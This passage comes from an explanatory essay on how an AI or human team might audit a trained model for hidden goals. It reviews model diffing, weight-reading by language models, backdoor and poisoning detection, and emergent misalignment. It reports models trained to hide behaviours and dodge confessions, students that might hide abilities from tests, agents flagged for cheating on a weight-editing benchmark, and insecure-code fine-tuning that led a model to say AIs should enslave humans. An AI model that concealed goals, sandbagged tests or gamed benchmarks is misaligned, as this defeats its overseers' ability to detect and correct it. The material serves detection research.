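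Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset is about the same subject, so a model can reduce its error by always representing that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the difference with its value in the original model. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

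If this explanation is right, the traces should fade with more varied training, and they did. When the researchers mixed 40,000 documents about false facts with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. One model also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, so there may have been less to find. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, left little or no trace.

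But narrow training can stand out even when the comparison also covers broad training. For models that had learned false facts after becoming chatbots, the agents did about as well when they compared the models with the original text predictor instead of the chatbot. A teacher might therefore notice a narrow stage late in a student's training even without the checkpoint from just before it.

Some of this information is available without looking inside either model. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores two versions of a model gave every possible next token. They listed the tokens whose scores had risen most at each position in ordinary text, then counted how often each token was listed. This method worked better than comparing activations with every data mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. In models with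 many hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

*Diff Mining* produces lists of words, which may be too crude to describe goals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model comparing two models' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences more abstractly. So a starting model can be useful even to an auditor who can query it but not inspect its weights.

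### The main direction of a weight change

The weights themselves can also be subtracted, without running either model. A common, cheap kind of fine-tuning called LoRA makes this especially simple, because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additions to them. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the resulting table of changes, ΔW, into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

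Each piece responds to one pattern v in the activations it receives and adds one direction u to the output. The number σ sets its strength, and the strongest piece comes first. If a change has two pieces with strengths 4 and 1, the first accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the change's squared size.

In AuditBench's models, one piece often dominates the change in weights. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes an attempt to preserve the hidden behaviour and remove the later training against confessing by keeping only the strongest piece of each change. Each altered model answered 15 questions inviting a confession, and GPT-5 read the answers and named ten possible behaviours. One model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, had dodged such questions before it was altered. Afterwards, it said it might be overly agreeable with users who had certain professional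 affiliations.

The success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents about their behaviour and 18–38% for those trained on example conversations. The same divide appeared with text completion, probably for the same reason, since only the models trained on documents had learned to describe their behaviour.

AuditBench also suits the method because each model has one hidden behaviour. On the model with 52 reward-model errors, keeping one piece revealed none of the errors, while keeping three revealed three, and GPT-5 began to flag that reward models might be involved. The authors stress that they have not confirmed that the strongest piece contains the hidden behaviour, and there is no strong theoretical reason why training would isolate the behaviour so neatly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which presents the same method, reports that a black-box method performed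 equally well by amplifying differences between two models' output scores.

Zhong and Raghunathan, in *Watch the Weights* (2025), used the main directions of the change in a model's weights to detect when it was responding to a planted trigger. When they subtracted the original weights from the finished ones, they detected the triggers perfectly in five models. Without the subtraction, the method still worked perfectly on two of the five but did no better than chance on another. They suspect that the random numbers from which training began had obscured the signal.

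*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several model-diffing methods on the same small models, each with a planted behaviour and a trigger. The best method used the J++ lens to translate the main directions of the weight change into words, and in 11 of 12 tests a word related to the behaviour was among the first ten. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and no single method worked on every version of the models.

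They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in a control model, where it had no effect. The method detected what the model had learned to recognise, but only a further test could show whether that changed the model's behaviour. A trainer can easily train such controls, but an outside auditor without the data usually can't.

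### Training a model to describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried to get a description of the weight changes directly from the fine-tuned model. The researchers made 4,760 copies of a model, each with a different weight change that made it bring up one topic, such as basketball, whenever a prompt contained a secret code. They used 4,660 of these copies to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any copy. They trained the adapter to make a copy correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

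On the 100 copies held back for testing, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with one small model and 4.82 with another. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored about 1.2. The adapter needed no code to reveal the topic, and it still scored about 4.7 when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training.

The first adapter failed on any other kind of change. The researchers trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and it scored well on news. When they swapped the two adapters, the scores fell to between 1.08 and 1.25, close to the score with no adapter. A trainer using this method would need training examples that resembled the unwanted goal, but it most needs to find goals it hasn't thought of.

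Adapters trained to name the secret code instead of the topic got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding a behaviour. For example, a program might store its password in scrambled form and print "yes" when somebody enters the right one. Anyone who reads the code can see that it can print "yes", but working out the password may be infeasible. Similarly, a teacher might learn that its student can sabotage code without learning when it would do so.

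More varied training appears to help with the first problem. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that an adapter trained on six categories of behaviour beat every other black-box and white-box tool on AuditBench. The AuditBench models differed from the adapter's training examples in both their behaviours and how they had acquired them, so the result is evidence that adapters can generalise, at least from some planted behaviours to others.

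### Predicting traits from the data

A teacher can also look for trouble before it trains the student. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to predict which character traits a dataset will encourage. Given a trait such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), an automated system writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The *persona vector* is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases:

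p = average h with the trait − average h without it

Steering with p makes the model more sycophantic, so the vector doesn't merely accompany the trait.

To assess a dataset, researchers have the model answer the dataset's prompts before fine-tuning, then measure the difference between its average activations on those answers and on the dataset's answers. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of the work, reports that the more closely this difference lined up with the persona vector, the more the trait increased after fine-tuning, across eight datasets. For example, if the persona vector p points along the second of two activations, and the average moves from (0.3, 0.2) on the model's own answers to (0.3, 0.7) on the dataset's, the data push towards the trait by 0.5.

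Anthropic then applied the method to a large collection of real conversations. Training on the samples that scored highest for a trait increased the trait more than training on random samples. Some of these high-scoring samples had passed screening by a language model. Requests for romantic roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and training on answers to vague questions made the model more likely to make things up. But somebody has to name a trait before a persona vector can be computed for it.

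Reading the training data, without looking inside the model, can also help predict failures. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured changes in 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. They had an AI agent investigate each dataset and a second AI rate how strongly the dataset pushed towards each failure. A dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared after training.

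It is easier to tell that a dataset is harmful than to predict what it will do to a particular model. Frontier models given 100 examples from a dataset were poor at predicting individual failures. When one failure had appeared and another hadn't, they gave the first a higher probability 48% to 65% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A system that combined an agent's ratings with other information, such as how common each failure was, reached 80%, which would be useful for screening data. But the researchers used datasets of 1,000 examples with fixed answers to imitate, measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and did not test training by reward.

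### The same code with a different lesson

The best-known example of data having unexpected effects is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes gave violent advice or declared that AIs should enslave humans. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

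In another version of the data, the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. The answers were the same, but training on them did not cause similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent the answers seem to imply. Somebody who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, but giving a teacher flawed code on request doesn't suggest malice. What a model learns depends on how it interprets the examples, and that interpretation isn't written in the data.

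The effect of training data depends partly on the starting model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had originally learned well than from tasks it had learned badly. Apparently trivial details matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. Screening the data can also fail. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment can pass to a model through number sequences even after researchers remove every number with bad associations.

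Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse harmful behaviour with no particular aim, so it is not quite the same as acquiring a hidden goal. But if training on 6,000 short programs can have effects this hard to foresee, a trainer can't expect to infer a model's goals from a much larger and more varied dataset.

Checkpoints can show when such a change happens. Betley and colleagues tested checkpoints of a smaller model every ten steps. For about 40 steps, training on secure and insecure code had similar effects on the probability the model gave to misaligned answers. After that, the probability kept rising only in the models trained on insecure code. Their coding had diverged from that of the secure-code models earlier and kept changing, so stopping early would not have separated the skill from the misalignment.

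A teacher must decide what to measure before it can plot a curve like this, and a single overall number can mislead it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar rates of misalignment could behave very differently, and that a low rate could hide a large change in a model's behaviour.

Finding where a tendency comes from may require checkpoints from much earlier in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors at different points while a model was learning to predict text. Vectors from early on could still steer the finished chatbot. The paper concludes that later training mostly adjusts how strongly a model expresses traits it can already represent. A trainer that compared the model only before and after this later training might see a trait get stronger without seeing how the model came to represent it.

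### When everything changes at once

Model diffing works best when a trusted model undergoes one small change, so it may be less useful after broad distillation. Suppose a teacher trains a student from random weights to imitate it on everything from cookery to programming. Subtracting the random weights removes some noise but leaves everything the student has learned, including grammar, facts, skills and any goals. If the student starts from another company's model instead, the difference will be smaller, but the student may have inherited a flaw from that model, as network A did.

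The trainer could divide training into stages and compare each checkpoint with the last, which would give it many smaller differences to interpret. But if each stage is as varied as the whole of training, each difference will be just as varied. Minder and colleagues found little they could interpret after ordinary chat training, even with a clean starting model for comparison.

In distillation, the teacher can also use itself as the model for comparison. The method in *Diff Mining* works across different network designs as long as both models divide text into the same tokens, so a teacher could look for words to which its student gives unexpectedly high scores. Some differences would arise because the student is smaller and knows less. The teacher would also have to trust its own goals, because an unwanted goal that the student had copied faithfully would not show up as a difference.

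A teacher can also train two students in the same way except for one part of the data, then compare them. In the auditing games described in *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained a benign model and a harmful one that performed almost identically on benign data, and another team had to tell which was which. With language models, the effective methods required hints about the kind of harm to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) distinguished seven AuditBench models from their starting model by how fast they learned new examples, but the examples had to be related to each hidden behaviour.

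Agents that compare models may reduce the need for hints. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents with access to two models beat agents with access to one when the difference was subtle. On a model with a secret behaviour, the agents found real differences but not the intended one. The authors attribute this to how the model was made. A list of real differences that omits the important one would be dangerous for a trainer, because every item on it would prove correct when checked.

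Human developers can do all of this too. A company that trains a model has its starting weights, data, rewards and checkpoints, and can train as many controls as its budget allows. As Goel and colleagues point out, the auditing game with the reward-pleasing model withheld the starting model from its players, so its results probably understate what the model's own developers could have found. These records give an AI teacher an advantage over an outside auditor, but not over a human team that trained the same student.

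## Can a language model read another network's raw weights?

A human team can use every method described so far, from probes to model diffing. But hardly anyone could say something useful about a network by reading a page of its weights, which are numbers such as −0.31, 0.07 and 0.52. A language model can take in a hundred thousand of them at once. If an AI teacher has an ability that human developers lack, reading weights directly is a likely candidate.

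### Networks trained to read networks

In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers don't simply train a model to interpret a network's weights, since the weights determine everything the network does. Researchers had already spent several years on related problems. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) review the resulting field, in which specialised networks analyse, represent or generate the weights of other networks.

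Raw weights are hard to read partly because many different lists of weights describe the same function. In the fault-reporting network B, doubling w₁ to 2 and halving v to 0.5 leaves every output unchanged. The order of the hidden units is also arbitrary, and a layer of 32 units can be ordered in 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. A network that reads weights has to learn to treat all these lists as equivalent.

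Most of the early work predicted a single number or a training setting. In 2020, for example, researchers used simple statistics of networks' weights to predict how accurate the networks were. The predictions accounted for at least 98% of the variation in accuracy, but we can't infer a network's goals from its accuracy.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read the weights of transformers (the type of network behind language models) and answer in words. These transformers had only about 2,000 weights each. The researchers first taught the language model to work out what a small network would output for a given input. When it had to compute one whole block of the network in a single step, its accuracy stuck at 45%. It had found a shortcut, because ignoring the block's weights and using only the block's input gives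 45.1%. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers split the work into five steps and used ordinary code for the simple operations in between. The language model could extract what it needed from the weights but couldn't chain the operations together by itself.

Kabra and colleagues also trained a reader to answer questions about harmless oddities, such as neurons that never fire, and tested whether it could spot planted backdoors, which were not in its training data. With the standard kind of backdoor, a backdoored network got a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time. With a mixture of four kinds, some designed to evade detection, this fell to 81%. The setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors also flagged a fifth of the clean networks. Unlike the adapters in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*, the reader needed no original model for comparison. But Kabra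 and colleagues think it detects statistical traces that backdoors tend to leave, rather than the backdoor itself.

### Games, shapes and a stuck car

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model could read weights without being trained to do so. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network and asked which video game the network had learned to play. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the network. It correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence. The researchers use the term *weight-space programming* for reading, writing and editing weights directly.

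The experiments gave Astra very different kinds of access, which the blog post's headline claims tend to blur. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) distinguishes these kinds of access. Five of the tasks were as follows.

| Task | Weights in the network | Could Astra use Python? | Did it run the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | no | no | 4 of 4 right |
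| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | no | no | 3 of 3 right |
| Name the language a text model learned and find the parts that copy text | 7.2 million | yes | no | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | no | no | success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Improve a language model at maths | 800 million | yes | yes | score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The car had to cross a strip but never managed to. After Astra changed 6,073 of the network's weights (3.5%), the car backed up and jumped over the strip.

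Reading weights from the numbers alone, without running code, would be a new ability. With Python, an AI can multiply tables of weights and look for patterns, as human researchers have done for years. Astra found the copying parts of the text models this way, using a method that human researchers had already published but the prompt didn't mention. Neel Nanda thought that Astra is surprisingly good at old-fashioned mechanistic interpretability and that nothing spooky is going on. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, suggested in Hindustan Times that Astra probably learned these skills from earlier experiments by humans.

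The evidence for reading without code was also thin at first. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the MIT researchers for releasing their complete logs but points out that some of their claims rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems the researchers designed themselves.

### Why Qwen got better at maths

The result that attracted the most attention concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Astra changed 131,072 of its 800 million weights, or 0.016%, and the model's score on the maths test MATH-500 rose sixfold. The gain came from reducing Qwen's tendency to repeat the same lines of reasoning until it ran out of space, a problem its documentation warns about, rather than from any new maths. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports the scores alongside the share of MATH-500 answers that hit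 the limit of 32,768 tokens.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school maths) | IFEval (following instructions) | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| After the edit | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

The share of answers that finished rose from 7% to 67%, which is enough to explain the gain in maths. It also explains the gain in instruction following, since loops spoil any long answer.

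Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that the edit amounts to activation steering. Suppose a layer multiplies its activations a by a table of weights W and adds the result Wa to the model's running state. If we add the table d sᵀ to W, the layer produces

(W + d sᵀ)a = Wa + (s · a)d

so it pushes the state in the fixed direction d, with a strength s · a that depends on the current activations. With a = (1, 3), s = (0, 0.5) and d = (0, −1), the strength is 1.5 and the push is (0, −1.5). Astra found its direction by writing short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, and comparing the model's activations on them. Its prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem, and it had read some of Qwen's answers to confirm this before it looked for a cause.

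Astra's approach still showed some ingenuity, since Wang and colleagues found that the texts it invented gave a much better direction than Qwen's real answers did. But Astra took about eight hours and 28 runs of the network to choose which weights to change and by how much. Barry got the same effect in a few minutes with a standard optimisation method, changing an eighth as many weights. The improvement also shrinks sharply under other settings for how Qwen selects words.

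Astra could not do the same for Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. The MIT researchers concluded that editing weights could remove an obstacle to an ability the model already had but couldn't add a new ability. That may be too pessimistic. In *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 could write programs, run the network and try several edits. One network could follow commands that combined "walk", "look" and "run" with other words but always failed when the verb was "jump". Opus 5.5 wrote a program that moved the network's representation of "jump" to the average of the other three. This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the "jump" combinations from 0% to 99.8%. The network could already combine other commands, so fixing it took much less than making Gemma good at algebra would have.

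The Qwen experiment provides little evidence that a teacher could find hidden goals. The fault was obvious in 93% of the student's answers, and Astra had information about it before searching the weights.

### What gives the game away

The day after the MIT post appeared, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day attempt to repeat its experiment. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts, three for each of the four networks. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each table, both models did no better than chance, so their correct answers had depended on how the weights were arranged.

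Language models have only recently become able to identify the game a network plays from its raw weights. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer, "Freeway", for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, identified 28 of 29 correctly. Smaller models are less reliable. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found that Qwen 3.8 27B could identify a game while running on his laptop, but Goworek and colleagues found that it was right in 38% of 132 attempts.

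Most of the information was in the first layer. The games take place on a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt tells the reader which inputs stand for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If nothing ever appears in a square during training, the weights from that square's inputs get no training signal and stay close to their small starting values. The first layer therefore contains a rough map of where things appeared. A plot of the sizes of these weights shows Breakout's paddle along the bottom row, or the maze in Pac-Man.

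To test whether Astra could read more than the map, the researchers trained networks on three games they chose. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described an agent that moves down past moving hazards to reach a moving target, but called the game Frogger and never identified the target as the source of the hazards.

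Astra did better in one of its three attempts at the third game, a shooter whose player never leaves the middle row. It reasoned that the "up" and "down" actions had strong weights although the player never moved up or down, so they had to do something else, and it concluded with 64% confidence that they fired shots. The other two attempts missed this. Astra can therefore sometimes infer what an action does, but not reliably, even though these networks are small, with about as many weights as a very short novel has words.

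### A forest that looked like a frog

Labelled inputs make the games easier. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and told it only which inputs were red, green and blue. Opus 5.5 had no tools, but some of its deductions were impressive. For example, it worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three updates. The network stored a statistic that starts at 1 and by default keeps 90% of its old value at each update, and many of the stored values were near 0.9³ = 0.729.

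Opus 5.5 was much less reliable at identifying what the networks had learned to recognise. It labelled one network an animal classifier with 70% confidence, when the network actually sorted satellite photos into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. It treated a feature that responded most strongly to trees as evidence for "frog". It also associated networks trained on fast food with CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, and networks trained on Japanese characters with handwritten digits.

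The most telling test used a network that really had learned CIFAR-10. Normally, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles. Ahmed reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which didn't affect the network's accuracy. Opus 5.5 correctly grouped those four outputs from the weights but named them from memory of the usual order, so it labeled cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly.

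Ahmed ran most of the tests once, on a single model, and doesn't claim that Astra would fail in the same way. The Turing Institute's results suggest that memory alone doesn't explain the readings. When an early Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes, Astra identified exactly those six. But both studies found that the models read networks best near their inputs and outputs, which have a meaning outside the network, and worst in the layers between. Ahmed proposes a more direct test: give the model a particular input and ask for the network's exact output, which it could work out only by following the calculation through every layer.

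An AI teacher that expects its student to be loyal may find real structure in the student's weights and mistake it for evidence of loyalty.

### Writing a student instead of training it

A teacher could avoid some of these problems by writing a student's weights itself. Astra wrote a Breakout network from scratch that scored 517, and the replication scored 514, 550 and 307. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning, but it was probably a weak baseline, since better-tuned training reaches much higher scores.

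Networks written this way are easy to read. In Astra's network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many units act as simple switches. A trained network, by contrast, uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small. Goworek and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to each translate Astra's network into Python without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

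This would nearly solve the problem if a useful student could be written like a program. But the same approach did badly at recognising handwritten digits, for which nobody has a short list of rules. Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 97% for training. Language is far less rule-like than digits, so a teacher will have to train any student that can write and plan, and will then still need to read a trained network.

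### Finding the poisoned model

The MIT researchers suggested that AIs might one day audit models without running them. Goworek and colleagues tested this on language models with 190 million weights. They poisoned some of the models by training them to write gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. They then gave Astra a normal model and a poisoned one as text files and asked which was poisoned. Astra could open the files but couldn't run code.

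| What Astra compared | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Normal model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Normal model and one poisoned in extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless add-on and one that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Harmless add-on and one with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

The second result is weak evidence, since somebody who guessed would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. For 23 of 32, the corresponding figure is 1%. (The add-ons are adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B.)

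Even the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. A few rare tokens had well-trained weights in the poisoned model but still had their starting values in the normal one, so Astra decided that these tokens were the trigger. They were probably traces of the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the model's whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that somebody had trained it to stop writing early. Astra did not find a trigger or correctly describe what a poisoned model or harmful add-on did in any of the tests.

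Astra also knew that one of the two models was bad, which a teacher would not know about its student.

### A benchmark for reading and repair

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, put together 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. Agents can analyse the weights with code, but the benchmark monitors their calculations to prevent them from training a network or secretly running it. Some tasks allow a limited number of test runs. An agent's score on a task is

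S = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

where G is the share of the possible improvement achieved, D is the damage to the network's other abilities, and u and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets used. If an agent achieves 60% of the possible improvement, lowers performance on other tests by 10 percentage points, and uses half of each budget, it scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.43.

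| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Read a network's properties | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repair a fault | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Tell an impossible edit from a hard one | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Write a network from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compress a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Opus 5.5 averaged 0.535 across the five types. On the 38 tasks both models attempted, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.568 and Opus 5.5 0.546. These figures are lower bounds, because automatic checks flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 38 as possible cheating, and flagged runs score zero until a person reviews them. Marasini and colleagues didn't report results for Astra.

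Agents scored high on the reading tasks. One of those tasks matters to a teacher: using the change in a model's weights to identify the concept it learned in fine-tuning. Agents did much worse at repairing language models. None came close to matching gradient descent, and their edits often damaged other abilities. This conflicts only partly with the Qwen result, since four of the repair tasks concern reasoning loops and Opus 5.5 made some progress on three of them.

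In the third type of task, an agent has to decide whether a model lacks a skill or has it but something is blocking it. The Claude models did no better than guessing. This task may be the most relevant to hidden goals, because a teacher needs to make the same distinction to tell whether a student is hiding its abilities.

### Forty billion tokens

Size is a problem too. Written out as text, a weight such as −0.180 takes about five tokens, counting the separator. A student with 8 billion weights would therefore take

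8,000,000,000 × 5 = 40,000,000,000 tokens.

Some models accept a million tokens at once, enough for 200,000 weights at five tokens each. The driving network just fits, at about 860,000 tokens, but the 8-billion-weight student would fill 40,000 context windows of that size. Even if the weights were rounded more coarsely, to two tokens each, the student would still fill 16,000.

Reading all this text is feasible. One copy of the teacher reading a million tokens a minute would finish in 28 days, and a thousand copies would finish in 40 minutes. But no copy would see much of the calculation at once. A single table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, an ordinary size for one part of such a model, would fill 84 windows. A weight's effect depends on weights in earlier and later layers, which would be in other windows, and 40,000 windows form about 800 million pairs. The copies could write summaries for each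 other, but without knowing which weights matter, they may leave out important ones.

In the Turing Institute's tests, some runs with Qwen 3.8 27B reached their limit after about 10 million tokens of input. Two models with 190 million weights each take 1.9 billion tokens to write out, so those runs read at most about half a percent of the weights.

Kabra and colleagues feed weights to a model more compactly by turning each row of a table into a single token. With rows of 4,096 weights, the 8-billion-weight student would take about 2 million tokens. But their rows were only 8 or 16 numbers long, and nobody knows whether a model could recover the information it needs from a token that stands for thousands of weights. Kabra and colleagues consider the direct approach impractical beyond a few million weights.

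Using code works better, because a program can multiply two large tables without printing them. But an AI that uses code reads the results of the analyses it chose to run, as a human researcher would, rather than the weights themselves.

### From a task to a goal

If a reader correctly says that a network reports faults in programs, that description fits both network A, which reports them only when somebody will check, and network B, which always does. Likewise, in the experiment with keys and boxes, "opens boxes with keys" would describe both an agent that wanted open boxes and one that wanted keys. From the name of a task, the teacher learns only what the student practised, which the teacher already knew.

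The closest thing to a test of reading goals comes from medicine. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks, most with 433 weights, to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. A network should refer a request to a physicist if the request breaks any of four rules. In some training sets, requests that broke one rule always broke a second, so a network could get a perfect score in training without applying the first rule. This is the same ambiguity as between A and B.

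Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights but no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 12 that had learned to ignore a rule and all 3 with an outdated threshold. It then repaired each of the 16, typically by changing three weights. So a language model can identify from a very small network's weights which of two rules it follows, even when both rules succeed equally in training.

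But a simple statistic, such as which inputs had the weakest weights in the first layer, found the same flaws, although the researchers chose it knowing what kind of flaw to look for. Testing the networks against the written rules found every flaw. Opus 5.5 also found only one of three hidden triggers and, without being pressed for an answer, cleared only two of five healthy networks. In seven early trials with more reasoning, it used about 480,000 tokens on each network and reached no conclusion in over an hour.

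The results are worse for language models. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two copies of a model with 270 million weights, one of which had learned to agree with its user. Astra couldn't tell from the weights which was which. It succeeded once it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which show which parts of a text a model attends to as it processes the text. The test used only one pair of models, but agreeing with users across many subjects is much more like a goal than the name of a game is.

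A better experiment would keep the task fixed and vary only the goal. Researchers could train several hundred small agents from different random starting weights, all on the same levels, with more boxes than keys. They would then test each agent on levels with spare keys and sort the agents by whether they kept collecting keys, without showing the results to the model that reads the weights. The training levels should be the same because that model might otherwise recognise where objects had appeared and infer the goal from that. If all the agents behaved alike, the researchers would have to vary the training slightly and check whether the variation alone left a trace in the weights.

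The reader would receive only the weights and would have to predict what each agent does on new levels. Asking for predictions instead of descriptions means that a merely plausible story earns no credit. Given 100 pairs of agents, one from each group, a reader that guessed at random which was the key collector would get 60 or more right less than 3% of the time. The researchers would also need to compare the results with those from shuffled weights, simple statistics, and a reader that saw only the agents' behaviour in training. If reading the weights worked better than all of these, they could repeat the experiment with larger agents, and eventually with language models, to find the size at which it stops working.

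## What would an AI teacher have that a human team lacks?

AI teachers already exist. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol independently carried out later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. But OpenAI's researchers can inspect Luna as closely as Sol can, and they can have Sol help. An AI teacher has an advantage over a human team only if it has something the team can't get by running today's models. The ability to read raw weights, for example, isn't such an advantage, because the team can give the same weights to GPT-6 Astra.

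### A million copies

An AI teacher could have thousands of copies of itself inspecting a student day and night. How much they learned would depend on whether their method produced more evidence with more work. It would if they changed one detail of a prompt at a time and collected 30 new responses after each change, because each test shows whether that detail affects the student's behaviour. Testing a thousand changes takes 30,000 responses and reveals much more about the student's behaviour than testing ten.

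By contrast, even a million copies searching at random would almost certainly miss a sufficiently rare trigger. If the trigger is a ten-token phrase, a random 100-token prompt has about a 10⁻⁴⁵ chance of containing it. If each copy tried a million prompts a second for a year, together they would try about 3 × 10¹⁹ prompts and have about a 3 × 10⁻²⁶ chance of ever hitting the phrase.

Most auditing falls between these two cases. Running more agents helped in Anthropic's auditing experiments, but copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes. These shared mistakes partly explain the tool-to-agent gap, since agents often had the relevant evidence and failed to recognise it.

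AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports an experiment in which agents were given the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive directions but soon dropped them on the basis of poor data, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent, so a shortage of labour can't explain the result.

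Human teams also already use a lot of AI labour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, at list prices. OpenAI estimates that agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. An AI teacher might still work faster than such a team, because it wouldn't have to wait for people to read its findings, but the extra speed wouldn't give it a new kind of evidence.

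### A student that is bad at hiding

Hiding a goal takes skill, because the student has to recognise tests, keep its answers consistent and avoid mentioning its plans where the teacher might see them. A student much weaker than its teacher may fail at some of this, which would make ordinary behavioural tests more informative. A human team can get the same benefit by using its strongest model to test a small one.

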